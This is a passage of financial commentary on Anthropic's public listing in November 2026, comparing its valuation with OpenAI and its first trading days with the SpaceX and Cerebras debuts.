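OpenAI was the obvious comparison for Anthropic, though it had no public share price. In June, INDmoney's *Anthropic IPO Watch* put Anthropic at 20.5 times annualized revenue and OpenAI at 34 times, which made Anthropic look cheaper despite its higher valuation. But the OpenAI revenue figure was three months older than Anthropic's. Futurum Group added that Anthropic reports revenue gross, before subtracting what it passes on to partners, which makes its sales look larger than those of companies that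 report revenue net.

The fund manager Dan Niles told CNBC that a price war was hurting the two companies, and that their combined revenue growth had slowed from 75% in the second quarter to 48% in the third. Growth of 48% a quarter would still multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year, but few companies sustain that rate. Niles put their combined third-quarter losses at about $8.4 billion. He must have left out some costs, because OpenAI alone had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, including stock awards.

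Skeptics could point to Anthropic's prospectus, which showed a loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, although much of that came from a one-off charge. The research firm New Constructs said in October that the company might be worth as little as $144 billion, or about $8 a share. PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, scored Anthropic on matters such as governance and dependence on a few suppliers.

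Large technology companies came up mostly as a comparison for Anthropic's size. Bhuiyan (2026) noted in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* that Anthropic was already one of the most valuable listed companies in the world at its first close.

### SpaceX as the warning

Investors cited SpaceX as an example of what could go wrong. Rob Hackel, who runs the brokerage RF Lafferty, told Reuters to expect volatility "like we had with SpaceX" and saw no need to buy on the first trade. Anyone who waited on 19 November could have bought for about 20% less the next day.

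Cerebras's fall seems to have had almost no effect on Anthropic's listing. Reuters, CNBC, InvestmentNews, Futurism and The Next Web did not mention Cerebras in their main reports on Anthropic's first two days, although Cerebras's shares had dropped much further than SpaceX's. SpaceX was closer to Anthropic in size, and far more people had owned its shares.

Some individual investors may have become more cautious after SpaceX's listing, but the evidence is mixed. On Anthropic's first day, 0.2% of the fund company Vanguard's self-directed customers bought its shares, compared with 0.5% for SpaceX. Across the market, individuals traded about $772 million of Anthropic shares that day, the most for any debut since Vanda Research began keeping records in 2012. Vanguard's customers may be more cautious than most individual investors. Anthropic's shares also traded for only half a day, which makes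 the comparison with SpaceX a little unfair and the trading record more striking.

### Anthropic becomes the barometer

Reuters called Anthropic a proxy for AI stocks in general, and Constantin expected people to watch it as a test of investors' appetite for AI. Commentators had said much the same about Cerebras in May and SpaceX in June, but the description fits Anthropic better because it sells AI models and little else. Reuters was already describing OpenAI's coming listing as "another test".

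In the week of Anthropic's debut, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. He was trying to raise money at the time, and AI shares were falling.

JJ Kinahan of the exchange operator Cboe suggested that heavy buying of call options, which pay off if a share price rises, would show that individual investors were backing Anthropic. Options on the company would start trading on Monday 23 November.

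That Monday, Huang returned to Nvidia and AI infrastructure shares rose sharply. In *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, Moadel (2026) reported that the Nasdaq-100 gained 5.8% but Anthropic's shares fell, and thought the company's governance and the supply of new shares might be to blame. Good news for Nvidia is also not always good for the companies that buy its chips.
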